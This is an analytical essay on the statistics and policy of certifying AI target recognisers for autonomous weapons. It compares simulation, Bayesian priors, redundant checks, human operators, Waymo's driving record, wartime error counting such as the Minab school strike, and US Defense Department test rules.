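The F-35 fighter shows how long it can take to build a simulator that testers will accept as evidence. American test ranges could not reproduce the dense modern air defences the aircraft was meant to face, so the Pentagon planned to run part of its operational testing in a simulator. In 2015 it abandoned the simulator that Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, was developing, and the US Navy began building a replacement, the Joint Simulation Environment. Pilots did not finish the 64 scored trials in it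 until September 2023. The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the aircraft in March 2024, more than four years later than planned, and the wait for the simulator was a major reason for the delay.

The delay came partly from building the software and partly from validating it by comparing simulated aircraft, sensors and threats with data from real ones. The work was worth doing, because no range could have staged the same battles. But the trials were meant to show how well pilots and aircraft fight, and 64 are too few to reveal much about rare errors. Even if every trial had gone perfectly, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 4.6 per cent.

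A simulator for a target recogniser would be easier to build than the F-35's in some ways, since it needs no cockpits or pilots. It would be harder in others, because it has to model whatever civilians drive, wear and carry, whereas the F-35's simulator had to model a known aircraft and a limited number of enemy systems.

### Trillions of simulated scenarios

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems says that fast simulation can examine a system's performance "over trillions of scenarios". The amount of computing is plausible, since 100,000 processors, each taking a tenth of a second per classification, would finish a trillion classifications in about 12 days. But the guidebook also notes that some software runs properly only in real time, which would rule out faster simulation.

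In most places, the guidebook distinguishes trillions of simulated scenarios from trillions of field trials. It explains that methods that cover huge numbers of cases rely on simplifying assumptions that sacrifice accuracy. It recommends checking large simulated tests against small, accurate live ones, and treats a mismatch as a likely sign of a flaw in the models. It also warns against relying too heavily on simulation, and says it should complement live testing rather than replace it. So the guidebook does not really conflict with Cummings's warning against testing weapons only in simulation.

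A simulator can vary only what somebody has modelled, so the guidebook goes too far in one passage when it says that simulation ensures comprehensive testing by addressing all operational conditions and edge cases.

The guidebook's validation advice also suits common outcomes better than rare ones. It recommends comparing the spread of live and simulated results as well as their average. Suppose a recogniser's scores have the same average and spread in live tests and in simulation, but one real civilian vehicle in 1,000 scores high enough to pass for a target and no simulated one does. The comparison would show no problem, although the field error rate is ten times the required rate.

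Simulation is much more useful for rejecting a recogniser than for approving one. Testers can check a simulated failure with only a few live trials. For example, if a simulated truck under netting fools the recogniser, they can put netting over a real truck and find out within a day whether that fools it too. If the recogniser succeeds in simulation, they still need about 30,000 live trials to rule out rare failures.

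For this reason, testers should be wary of the guidebook's suggestion to drop conditions in which the software is already known to succeed easily, so that expensive live tests can concentrate on more informative ones. Doing so helps find faults quickly, but the dangerous cases are those in which the recogniser succeeds in simulation and fails in the field, and some of these may have looked easy. A tester who sends only netted trucks to the range will not discover that the recogniser mistakes a plain white van with a wet roof for a target. At least some live trials therefore have to use a random sample of everything the recogniser will encounter, including vehicles on which it never failed in simulation.

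## Evidence from outside the trials: prior knowledge and independent checks

The figure of 29,956 trials assumes that testers know nothing about the recogniser beforehand and that every misidentification leads to an attack. But engineers have reasons to expect a system to work, and a weapon may need confirmation from a second recogniser, a person or a fixed rule before it strikes. Prior knowledge or independent checks could reduce the number of trials needed, provided that someone can justify the size of the reduction.

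### Prior knowledge as extra trials

In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a prior, which is a spread of beliefs about the error rate, and updates it with the test results. Under a flat prior, every error rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely before testing. With this prior, Winkler and colleagues give the 95 per cent upper limit after n error-free trials as about 3/(n + 1), instead of 3/n, so it saves one trial out of 29,956. A flat prior is also an odd assumption, because it implies a 50 per cent chance that the recogniser misidentifies more than half of all civilian vehicles.

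A prior that favours low error rates works like extra error-free trials. For one common family of priors, the upper limit on the error rate after n error-free trials is about 3/(n + b), where b increases with how strongly the assessor expects a low rate. If b is 20,000, showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 10,000 trials instead of 30,000, but the assessor has to justify that prior with evidence as strong as 20,000 error-free trials.

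A prior can also affect the result more than the assessor intended. In the contrast agent example, Winkler and colleagues start from the old agent's risk of 0.15 per cent and a 95 per cent chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75 per cent. By their reckoning, this prior carries only as much information as 28 patients. Yet after 167 patients without a reaction, the 95 per cent upper limit on the risk is 0.11 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent from the rule of three. Most of that reduction comes from the curve they fitted to the two starting beliefs, which puts most of the probability on risks very close to zero.

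### Conservative Bayesian inference

Zhao and colleagues designed their method, which is for self-driving cars, to avoid hidden assumptions of this kind. The assessor states only a belief that the evidence can support, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below some figure. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the final claim. The assessor need not hold that prior, which Salako and Muhammad describe as one the assessor could have held, given the evidence. If the assessor can justify more detailed beliefs, the result moves towards that of an ordinary Bayesian calculation, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

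The simplest case takes a few lines of algebra. Let R be the required rate, and let c be the assessor's confidence, before any trials, that the true rate is at most e, a figure lower than R. The harshest assumption about a good recogniser is that its rate is exactly e, since a lower rate would make an error-free test more likely. The harshest assumption about a bad one is that its rate is just above R, where it has the best chance of passing. After n error-free trials, Bayes' rule gives

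final confidence = c(1 − e)^n ÷ [c(1 − e)^n + (1 − c)(1 − R)^n]

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives, for small rates,

n ≈ ln(19 × (1 − c) ÷ c) ÷ (R − e)

where 19 is 0.95 ÷ 0.05. The table uses a required rate of one in 10,000 and an e of one in 100,000.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Error-free trials for 95% final confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 57,100 |
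| 50% | about 32,700 |
| 80% | about 17,300 |
| 90% | about 8,300 |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts with less than about 56 per cent confidence needs more trials than the zero-failure test requires, while one who starts with 95 per cent needs none, having already assumed the confidence that the trials are meant to establish.

The same pattern holds for the cars. The reduction from 275 million miles to 69 million assumes 90 per cent prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. With 10 per cent confidence, Zhao and colleagues' figure rises to 476 million miles. They point out that with a prior of this form, no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than e.

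The final 95 per cent is the probability that the recogniser meets the requirement, which many readers wrongly take an ordinary confidence level to be. However, this probability is only as reliable as the value of c.

An error during the test lowers confidence much more here than in an ordinary test. The harshest assumption about a good recogniser is now that it almost never errs, because the observed error would then be very unlikely. If the assessor cannot set any lower limit on the error rate, a single error reduces the conservative confidence to zero, and no further testing can raise it. With a lower limit of one in a billion, an assessor who starts with 90 per cent confidence needs about 122,600 trials if one is an error, compared with 47,400 in the ordinary one-error test. Salako and Muhammad suggest basing such a limit on benchmarks, where even the best pedestrian detectors make mistakes.

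### What could justify 90 per cent confidence

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing a prior on the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of safety faults. For recognisers, collecting that history would require very extensive testing. Showing that a single recogniser errs at most once in 100,000 vehicles takes about 300,000 error-free trials, so checking ten would take three million. The resulting prior would save about 21,700 trials on the eleventh.

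An earlier version of the same system is a more promising source of evidence. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death and its makers then update it. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the new version is no worse, it needs to drive about 19 million more miles. If the assessor is only 80 per cent confident, it needs about 170 million, far more than the original version drove. Retraining a network on new images may well make it better overall but worse on some kind of truck, so 99 per cent confidence would be hard to defend.

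Experts can also give their judgement directly. Salako and Muhammad describe formal methods for this, in which experts consider possible failures and rate how surprised they would be to see them. Nuclear risk assessments have used such methods where data were scarce. The methods make a judgement easier to audit but cannot supply knowledge the experts lack.

Zhao and colleagues' main suggestion, simple safety subsystems without machine learning, suits cars better than weapons. A car's emergency brake can work without identifying the obstacle, because stopping is right for nearly all obstacles. A weapon can always be stopped from attacking, but a subsystem to control when that happens would have to identify which trucks are civilian, which is the task the recogniser was built to do.

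Before testing, it is very hard to justify 90 per cent confidence that a learned recogniser on its own mistakes civilians for targets at a rate of only one in 100,000. Confidence of 50 per cent is easier to defend, but it does not reduce the amount of testing needed.

### Two checks instead of one

Designers can also use a less reliable recogniser and let the weapon attack only if a second check confirms the target. Suppose each check mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100 for a target. If their errors are independent, both make this mistake on the same vehicle once in 10,000. Showing a rate of one in 100 takes 299 error-free trials, so testers would need about 600 trials to test the two checks separately, instead of 30,000 to test the combined system.

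The driver-assistance company Mobileye used this argument in its 2017 paper on a formal model of self-driving safety. For a dangerous sensing error with a probability of one in a billion, it proposed testing separate sensing systems with on the order of 100,000 examples each, instead of testing the combined system with a billion.

The saving depends on independence. If each check errs at rate q and the correlation between their errors is r, then

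joint error rate = q² + r × q × (1 − q)

| Correlation between the two checks | Joint error rate when each errs once in 100 | Share of the first check's errors that the second repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 920 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 200 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100% |

A correlation of 0.1, which would count as weak in most fields, makes the joint error rate about eleven times higher.

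Testers can measure the joint rate by running both checks on the same vehicles, but showing that it is at most one in 10,000 takes 29,956 trials without a joint error, as many as for a single recogniser. Butler and Finelli likewise argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the low failure rates required of software that must almost never fail.

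Testers can still save some effort by running the first check on everything and the second only on the civilian vehicles that the first got wrong. If the second check gets 299 of these right and none wrong, it probably repeats fewer than one in 100 of the first check's errors. Collecting 299 errors still takes about 30,000 vehicles, but a slow or expensive second check has to examine only 299.

Requiring two checks to agree also means missing more targets. If each check finds 90 per cent of military vehicles and their misses are independent, both find only 81 per cent.

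### Programs that failed together

The best-known test of independence used software that decides whether to fire. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether they came from a threat that called for an interceptor. Each student's version had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million more.

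Six of the programs never failed, and the median program failed about once in 10,000 tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. One program failed on 71 tests, and a program from the other university also failed on all 71. Another pair from different universities failed together on 325 tests, compared with about two expected under independence. The correlation between that pair's failures was about 0.22, twice the value that raises the joint error rate elevenfold in the example above.

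Some joint failures occurred because programmers made the same geometry mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson suggest that shared mistakes may be the most likely to survive testing, since compilers and tests catch the careless slips that differ between programmers. If the same is true of recognisers, their rarest errors would also be the most correlated.

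The programmers also misjudged their own work. Their median estimate was that the program would be right 95 per cent of the time, which overstated the typical failure rate by a factor of about 500. Their error was on the cautious side, but expert judgement this inaccurate is a weak basis for a prior.

Some supporters of the method disputed the result, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccuracy. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and reached a similar finding. They gave the agents the same specification and tested 48 of the resulting programs, written in three languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, against an expected 115. Many of the programs had made the same mistake about the smallest circle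 that encloses three points.

Redundancy still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. If the programs had failed independently, the average for three would have been about 0.3. Ron and colleagues reasonably call the improvement useful, but a threefold improvement is far too small to justify replacing 30,000 trials with 600.

### Whether neural networks make the same mistakes

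Evidence from image recognition suggests that different neural networks tend to fail in similar ways, even though they learn from examples instead of following a programmer's reasoning. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) measured how consistently two observers err on the same images, and found more consistency between different networks than between different people. The paper warns that combining networks may bring less benefit than designers hope.

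Training data seems to affect how similar two networks' errors are more than design does. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), two copies of one network trained on different image collections had less similar errors than two networks of different design trained on the same collection. A second recogniser should therefore have its own training images and preferably its own kind of sensor. Even then, its errors may not be independent of the first recogniser's. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test* reports that errors stayed correlated when networks had separate training data and designs. Giving the networks different views of the same object reduced the correlation further, but not enough for testers to claim the full saving.

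Greater accuracy may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time; random choice would give 33 per cent. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies. This evidence is indirect because it concerns text and measures which wrong answer the models chose, rather than how often they were wrong together.

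Nagao and Machida (2026) point out in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* that no voting rule can correct an error that every detector makes. They propose measuring the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, which is the best that any way of combining them could achieve. Designers can use this measure to choose the least similar pair from several candidates. But all the candidates may still make the same error, such as classifying a farm truck carrying pipes as a rocket launcher.

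### A person as the second check

People may be a better second check than another network because their mistakes tend to differ from a network's. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022), young children and adults failed on the same noisy images, while networks failed on different ones. This difference may be shrinking, since in *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), networks built to generate images made errors more like people's, though a substantial gap remained.

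These comparisons involve people who judge an image by themselves, not operators who see a vehicle that the software has already marked as a target. In one of the Patriot shootdowns, the operator approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny", according to an analysis quoted by Brookings. Brookings also quotes Hawley, who studied the Patriot for the US Army, as saying that people are "very poor" at monitoring automated systems and stepping in when they fail.

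An operator who approves everything adds no protection. If the recogniser misidentifies one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as a target, an operator who rejects nine in ten of those errors reduces the combined rate to one in 10,000, while one who rejects only half reduces it to one in 2,000.

Testers can plant wrong reports to measure how often operators reject them. If operators reject all of 29 planted errors, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that operators would reject at least nine in ten such errors. This is one of the few places where a small test is enough. But the planted errors must be ones that the recogniser really makes, and about as rare as errors are in use, since a person who expects every second report to be wrong will look much harder. If one report in 31 is wrong, as in the earlier example, a test with 29 errors needs about 900 reports. Operators also differ, so the test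 needs many of them, working under realistic time pressure.

The result also holds only for that version of the recogniser. Zhao and colleagues note that as a self-driving car improves, its safety driver probably becomes less alert and more trusting, and so less able to take over when necessary. Suppose engineers improve a recogniser from one error in 1,000 to one in 10,000, but operators who used to reject nine in ten of its errors now reject only half. The tenfold improvement in the software then only halves the rate of mistaken attacks, from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000.

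Operators add more as a check on the recogniser if they have information it lacks, or if they judge the image before seeing its answer. An uncrewed weapon can also give them more time. Brookings reports a proposal by the analyst Larry Lewis that such systems be exposed to more risk so that they can move closer for a better look before attacking. The closer view is also a partly independent check.

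### Rules that hold whatever the recogniser reports

Some checks rely on location rather than recognition. A no-strike list gives the positions of hospitals, schools and other protected sites, and a geographic limit confines attacks to an approved area. The software that compares a position with a list is short enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods.

Such rules can prevent attacks on the civilians they cover even if the recogniser misidentifies every one of them. If an authority calculates the rate of mistaken attacks over all the civilians the weapon examines, the recogniser can then be less reliable for those the rules don't cover and still meet the same limit.

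| Share of civilian encounters that the rules cover | Highest acceptable error rate for the rest | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 30% | 1 in 7,000 | about 21,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 299 |

The rules greatly reduce the number of trials only if they cover almost everyone, and even then only because the risk is averaged over protected and unprotected civilians. With 90 per cent coverage, a driver whom the rules do not protect faces a risk of one in 1,000 each time the weapon examines the vehicle. If the authority wants a risk of one in 10,000 for every unprotected civilian, the rules do not reduce the number of trials.

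A rule can also fail because the information behind it is wrong. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after targeting staff mistook the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases used to catch such mistakes did not have the embassy's correct location, which checking the software would not have revealed.

Lists work best for things that don't move. They can protect a hospital, but not an ambulance on its way there or a family leaving town in a truck. A rule based on a physical property can protect some moving objects. For example, the Harpy homes in on radar emissions, so it will not strike a truck that emits none. But no comparably simple measurement distinguishes a farmer's truck from one carrying ammunition.

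## Building a record in use

A military could also collect the missing evidence in war, by fielding a recogniser on a small scale and extending its use as its record grows. This would test the recogniser in real conditions, though only those of that place and time, and some of its errors would kill people.

### How quickly a bad system reveals itself

Missions will probably expose a bad recogniser well before they can certify a good one. A recogniser that misidentifies one civilian vehicle in 1,000 has a 95 per cent chance of making at least one error in its first 3,000 encounters, which is three missions if each passes 1,000 civilian vehicles. Certifying a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without an error, or about thirty such missions.

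A recogniser exactly at the required rate makes three misidentifications on average over those thirty missions. A recogniser that errs ten times as often makes only one if the commander withdraws it after its first error. That error could still involve a car with a family in it, and the commander can react only to errors that somebody notices. If investigators notice one misidentification in ten, the worse recogniser makes ten on average before anyone withdraws it. With the same proportion noticed, 30,000 encounters without a noticed error would support a rate of only one in 1,000.

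Fielding a recogniser in stages limits the harm from each stage. By the rule of three, a recogniser whose error rate is at the upper bound after n error-free encounters would make about one misidentification, on average, over the next n/3. If an authority accepts that risk and starts from 3,000 error-free trials in representative conditions, the first stage would be 1,000 encounters and the second 1,333. The record would reach 30,000 error-free encounters, including the trials, after about eight stages. If the authority accepts only a tenth of a misidentification per stage, reaching the same total would take about 70 stages, with a review after each.

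### Running the recogniser without a weapon

A safer first stage is to let the recogniser classify objects while people make every decision to attack. Engineers record its classifications and later compare them with what the operators did. This tests the software on the civilians, weather and enemy of a real conflict, and its mistakes kill nobody as long as the operators never see its classifications.

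This kind of trial also needs much less checking than a labelled image test. The recogniser can mistake a civilian vehicle for a target only by reporting it, so investigators can ignore every vehicle it did not report. In the earlier example with 5 military vehicles for every 1,000 civilian ones, a run past 30,000 civilian vehicles produces about 90 correct target reports. Investigators would have to check only those 90 and any wrong reports, but they would have to settle every one, because a single unresolved report could be the error that fails the test.

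Comparing the recogniser with human operators is easier still. Vehicles that both misidentify add equally to both error counts, so investigators can judge which makes more errors without finding those vehicles. Suppose both judge the same 100,000 civilian vehicles, and investigators find 6 that only the recogniser misidentified and 15 that only the operators did. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this favourable to the recogniser would occur about 4 per cent of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the recogniser makes fewer errors.

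The recogniser's own error rate depends on the errors it shares with the operators. If the recogniser and the operators both mistook another four vehicles for targets, the recogniser's true rate is 1 in 10,000, but the disagreements alone suggest 0.6 in 10,000. Shared errors are also the hardest to find, because the operators will have attacked those vehicles and may have destroyed the evidence. Disagreements can mislead too. An operator may agree that a truck is a rocket launcher but hold fire because a school is nearby.

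A silent run does not test the conditions that change once the software controls a weapon. During the run, people choose where the drone flies and where its camera points, so the recogniser mostly processes images of places that someone chose to watch. An armed version might search whole districts by itself and examine vehicles from the steep angle of an attack dive. Civilians and enemy forces may also behave differently once they learn what attracts an attack.

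### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has the best-known safety record of any learned system that operates among the public. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo, about 200 times the distance Google's cars had covered by 2015. Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure is based on about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

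The reduction varies a good deal with the type of crash. The table counts crashes in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

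The smallest reduction is in rear-end crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Cummings suspects that self-driving cars sometimes cause such crashes by braking for obstacles that are not there. Waymo's totals do not show why a car slowed down, so they cannot confirm or rule this out.

The human figures come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties, excluding motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate because about 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It also counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles driven. Comparing Waymo's rate per vehicle with the human rate per crash would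 make Waymo look twice as bad as it is. The method does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and the record includes hardly any driving in snow.

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths, and does not report them separately. At the national death rate that RAND used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even a fleet with no deaths over that distance would fall just short of RAND's 275 million miles, and one death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million. Waymo expects its cars to prevent deaths, and it has good reasons for optimism even without a measured death rate. The cars don't speed or drive drunk, and they avoided most of the fatal crashes that its engineers reconstructed in simulation.

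An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, supports the main result on a smaller scale. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted only crashes that a driver would normally report to the police, and found 68 per cent fewer of them over about 50 million driverless miles. The difference ranged from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

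### What made that record possible

American regulators require companies to report crashes of self-driving cars, but not mileage. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. IIHS also discarded about a quarter of the crash reports because they did not describe real crashes on public roads with the automation switched on. It judged only 22 per cent of the remaining 736 serious enough to compare with police records. IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that the present reporting system is not good enough for continuous monitoring if driverless cars expand on a large scale.

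Even this imperfect system is mostly missing in war. A person hurt by a driverless car can call the police, go to hospital and sue the company. The survivors of a mistaken attack may live in territory that the attacker cannot visit, and the attacker usually controls the sensor recordings. Police records provide a human crash rate for Phoenix, but no one has a comparable count of the civilians whom soldiers correctly left alone. Waymo's cars also drive the same streets every day, among drivers who are not trying to make them crash.

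Waymo could also add cities one at a time and delay an expansion if the results were poor. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and San Francisco in 2022, followed by Los Angeles and then Austin. A military that has fielded a weapon for a six-week war may not have time for a second stage of deployment.

Waymo uses simulation and other tests to decide whether new software is safe enough to release, and afterwards uses the crash record to check whether that decision was sound. An army that relied on its field record alone would depend on that record more than Waymo does.

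### Whether anyone counts errors in war

Official figures on air strikes are often too favourable, even on something as simple as whether a bomb hit. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Defense Department reported that 80 per cent of the bombs dropped by F-117 stealth aircraft had hit their targets. In 1997 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated that a planned F-117 strike had a 41 to 60 per cent chance of hitting its target.

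The gap arose partly because the 80 per cent hit rate counted only strikes in which aircraft released bombs, about three-quarters of those planned. As a share of all planned strikes, the rate was 60 per cent. The auditors also found that about a third of the reported hits lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other data, and excluding those lowers the rate to about 40 per cent. This was a favourable case for record-keeping because the F-117 filmed its own attacks. It is much harder to establish that the driver of a destroyed truck was a farmer than that a bomb hit a building.

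An official answer about a mistaken strike can take months, as the deadliest known mistake of the 2026 war with Iran shows. On 28 February, the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab. In July, 25 US senators demanded the findings in a letter that the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published. The letter gives a reported toll of at least 175 people, including about 120 children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to the television station KEYT.

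Investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command in April. An official quoted by KEYT said the later delay was due to a need for further examination, because the failures went back years and involved several layers. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to withhold the findings until after the November elections. At the end of November, nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not published them.

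The reported causes have little to do with recognising objects in images. According to press reports cited by the senators, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site, once a naval facility, now looked like a school, but recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the authoritative targeting database. Reviewers looked at the site several more times without updating the database, and planners later ignored warnings that the intelligence was old. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) blames software in its headline, but its summary of the unreleased review lists outdated intelligence and cuts to civilian-harm staff alongside reliance on the AI system, Maven.

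*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

If these accounts are right, Minab might never appear as an error in a recogniser's record, because the weapon hit the site that planners had chosen and their mistake was about what the site had become. A record of the whole targeting process would have to include it. But dividing that one error by 13,000 targets would give a rate below one in ten thousand, which nobody should believe. Minab became known because so many children died, while a strike on a lone driver mistaken for a soldier might attract no attention.

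A usable record therefore needs an agreed way to look for errors. Investigators could examine a random sample of attacks, whether or not anyone has complained. If they examined 299 attacks and found that all had hit lawful targets, the upper bound on the share of mistaken attacks would be 1 per cent. That bound is per engagement and far looser than one in ten thousand. But the sample would be better evidence than 13,000 attacks that nobody checked, provided investigators could reach the sites and establish who had been there.

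### Retraining, new sensors and new theatres

A record applies only to the version of the recogniser that produced it. Suppose engineers retrain a recogniser every month, and each version encounters 5,000 civilian vehicles. After six months without an error, the combined record covers 30,000 vehicles and supports an average error rate of at most one in 10,000 across the six versions. The newest version could still be much worse than average, because its own 5,000 error-free encounters support a rate of at most about one in 1,670.

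Waymo combines miles from different software versions in the same way. It reasonably argues that most of the miles are recent and that dividing them into smaller groups would make each comparison less certain. Combining them works well for measuring how Waymo's service has affected road safety so far, but much less well for judging whether this month's software is safe. For that, Waymo relies on separate tests before release.

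Even small updates can matter. The US Department of Defense's manual on testing AI-enabled systems in realistic conditions, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), notes that training is partly random. Training a network twice on the same images can therefore produce two different recognisers.

Much of the old record can carry over to the new version if the military has saved the footage. Engineers can replay 29,956 stored encounters with civilians through the new version, and if it makes no errors, it has passed the same test as its predecessor. They need to check only the vehicles that the new version reports as targets and the old one did not, since investigators have already settled the rest. The replay is fair only if nobody used that footage for retraining, but the encounters that fooled the old version are the ones engineers most want to train on. If engineers keep adjusting each new version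 until it passes on the same footage, the replay gradually stops being an independent test.

Without the footage, the assessor has only the count of past successes. That count greatly reduces the testing needed only if the assessor is almost certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, as in Zhao and colleagues' example of the updated car.

A new sensor weakens the record more than retraining does, because engineers can run retrained software on old images but cannot use them to show what a different camera would have recorded. They could fly both sensors on the same aircraft for a time, so that investigators could score both systems after identifying each vehicle once, but the new system would still need its own 30,000 encounters.

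If the stored data include the terrain, weather and vehicle type for each encounter, testers can reweight the encounters to match a new theatre, but they can't account for conditions that were absent from the old war. A new enemy may also use disguises that don't appear in any earlier footage.

### American test rules and the office behind them

The manual provides for much of what a field record needs. It took effect in December 2024 and extends testing beyond purchase to the years when forces use a system. Testers must keep a set of test data that developers never see and that does not overlap with the training data. The set may combine real and synthetic examples. Programme managers must define in advance what will trigger a new test, and test plans must cover new sensors and data feeds. Testers must also document unexpected outcomes, help detect when incoming data start to differ from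 earlier data, and support reverting to a previous version if a system performs badly.

However, the manual sets no maximum rate for mistaking civilians for targets, and the three measures it names for every model could look good even when that rate is too high. Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are correct, precision is the share of target reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real targets that the system finds. The earlier recogniser examined 100,000 civilian and 500 military vehicles, with 10 misidentifications and 200 missed targets. If it had misidentified 100 civilians instead, ten times the required rate, its accuracy would have fallen only from 99.8 to 99.7 per cent and its recall would not have changed. Precision would have dropped from 97 to 75 per cent, but it also depends on the number of real targets because it is measured per target report. The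 manual lets testers add their own measures, and these should include the share of civilian objects mistaken for targets.

The manual concentrates on systems trained on examples that people have labelled (supervised learning), which include most target recognisers. It does not yet apply to generative AI or to systems trained by trial and error, because the department considers its test procedures for them immature.

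Rules like these need people to carry them out, and the Pentagon has been reducing the office responsible for them. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E, which issued the manual, to eliminate functions not required by law and cut its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes this order and a second one from November 2025, which requires the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements in order to field weapons faster. The law still requires DOT&E to approve the operational test plans of major programmes, but much of the work of building a record comes after those plans, when someone has to investigate errors and retest new versions.

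The audit is mainly about speed. GAO found that the department's testing policies did not fully follow the practices of leading companies, such as involving testers early and testing in repeated cycles. It made 13 recommendations, of which the department accepted seven in full and five in part. Testing in cycles would help engineers find faults sooner. It could also lead to more frequent versions, each with a shorter record unless the military saves its footage and replays it. GAO finished its draft before the November order, so it did not assess the order's effect on testing.

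### Fielding in stages or waiting

The best argument for early fielding comes from road safety. A RAND study cited by Waymo found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for nearly perfect ones. Supporters of autonomous weapons can similarly argue that if soldiers mistake civilians for targets more often than a recogniser does, each year of delay results in deaths that using the recogniser would have prevented.

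This depends on the recogniser being better, which a silent run could test. It also depends on how the military uses the improvement, since examining many more civilians can cancel out a lower error rate. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries currently use AI targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Waymo's cars mostly replace trips that somebody would have made anyway, whereas faster targeting can lead to attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

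The people who bear the risk differ as well. Residents of Phoenix can complain to elected officials, and a regulator can take cars off the road, but civilians in a war zone have no say in whether an enemy's recogniser moves from its first stage to its second. They also have no say in which soldiers an enemy sends, as supporters can point out, but this justifies fielding the recogniser only if there is already evidence that it is no worse than the soldiers.

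The AI company Anthropic argued for waiting in February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and refused to supply them for that purpose. He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable. The refusal carries some weight because Anthropic had a commercial interest in selling to the military. But Amodei gave no error rate and was discussing general-purpose models, so his statement is weak evidence about a recogniser built only to find radars or warships.

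While it waits, a state can collect evidence by running its recognisers silently in conflicts where people already make the decisions, saving the footage, and investigating a random sample of its own attacks. If it later arms the recogniser, it can start by targeting radars and warships far from civilians, where an error is least likely to kill a bystander. But success there would not justify using it against trucks in a town, because a recogniser that has encountered only a few dozen civilian vessels at sea has almost no record with civilians, however many missions it has flown.
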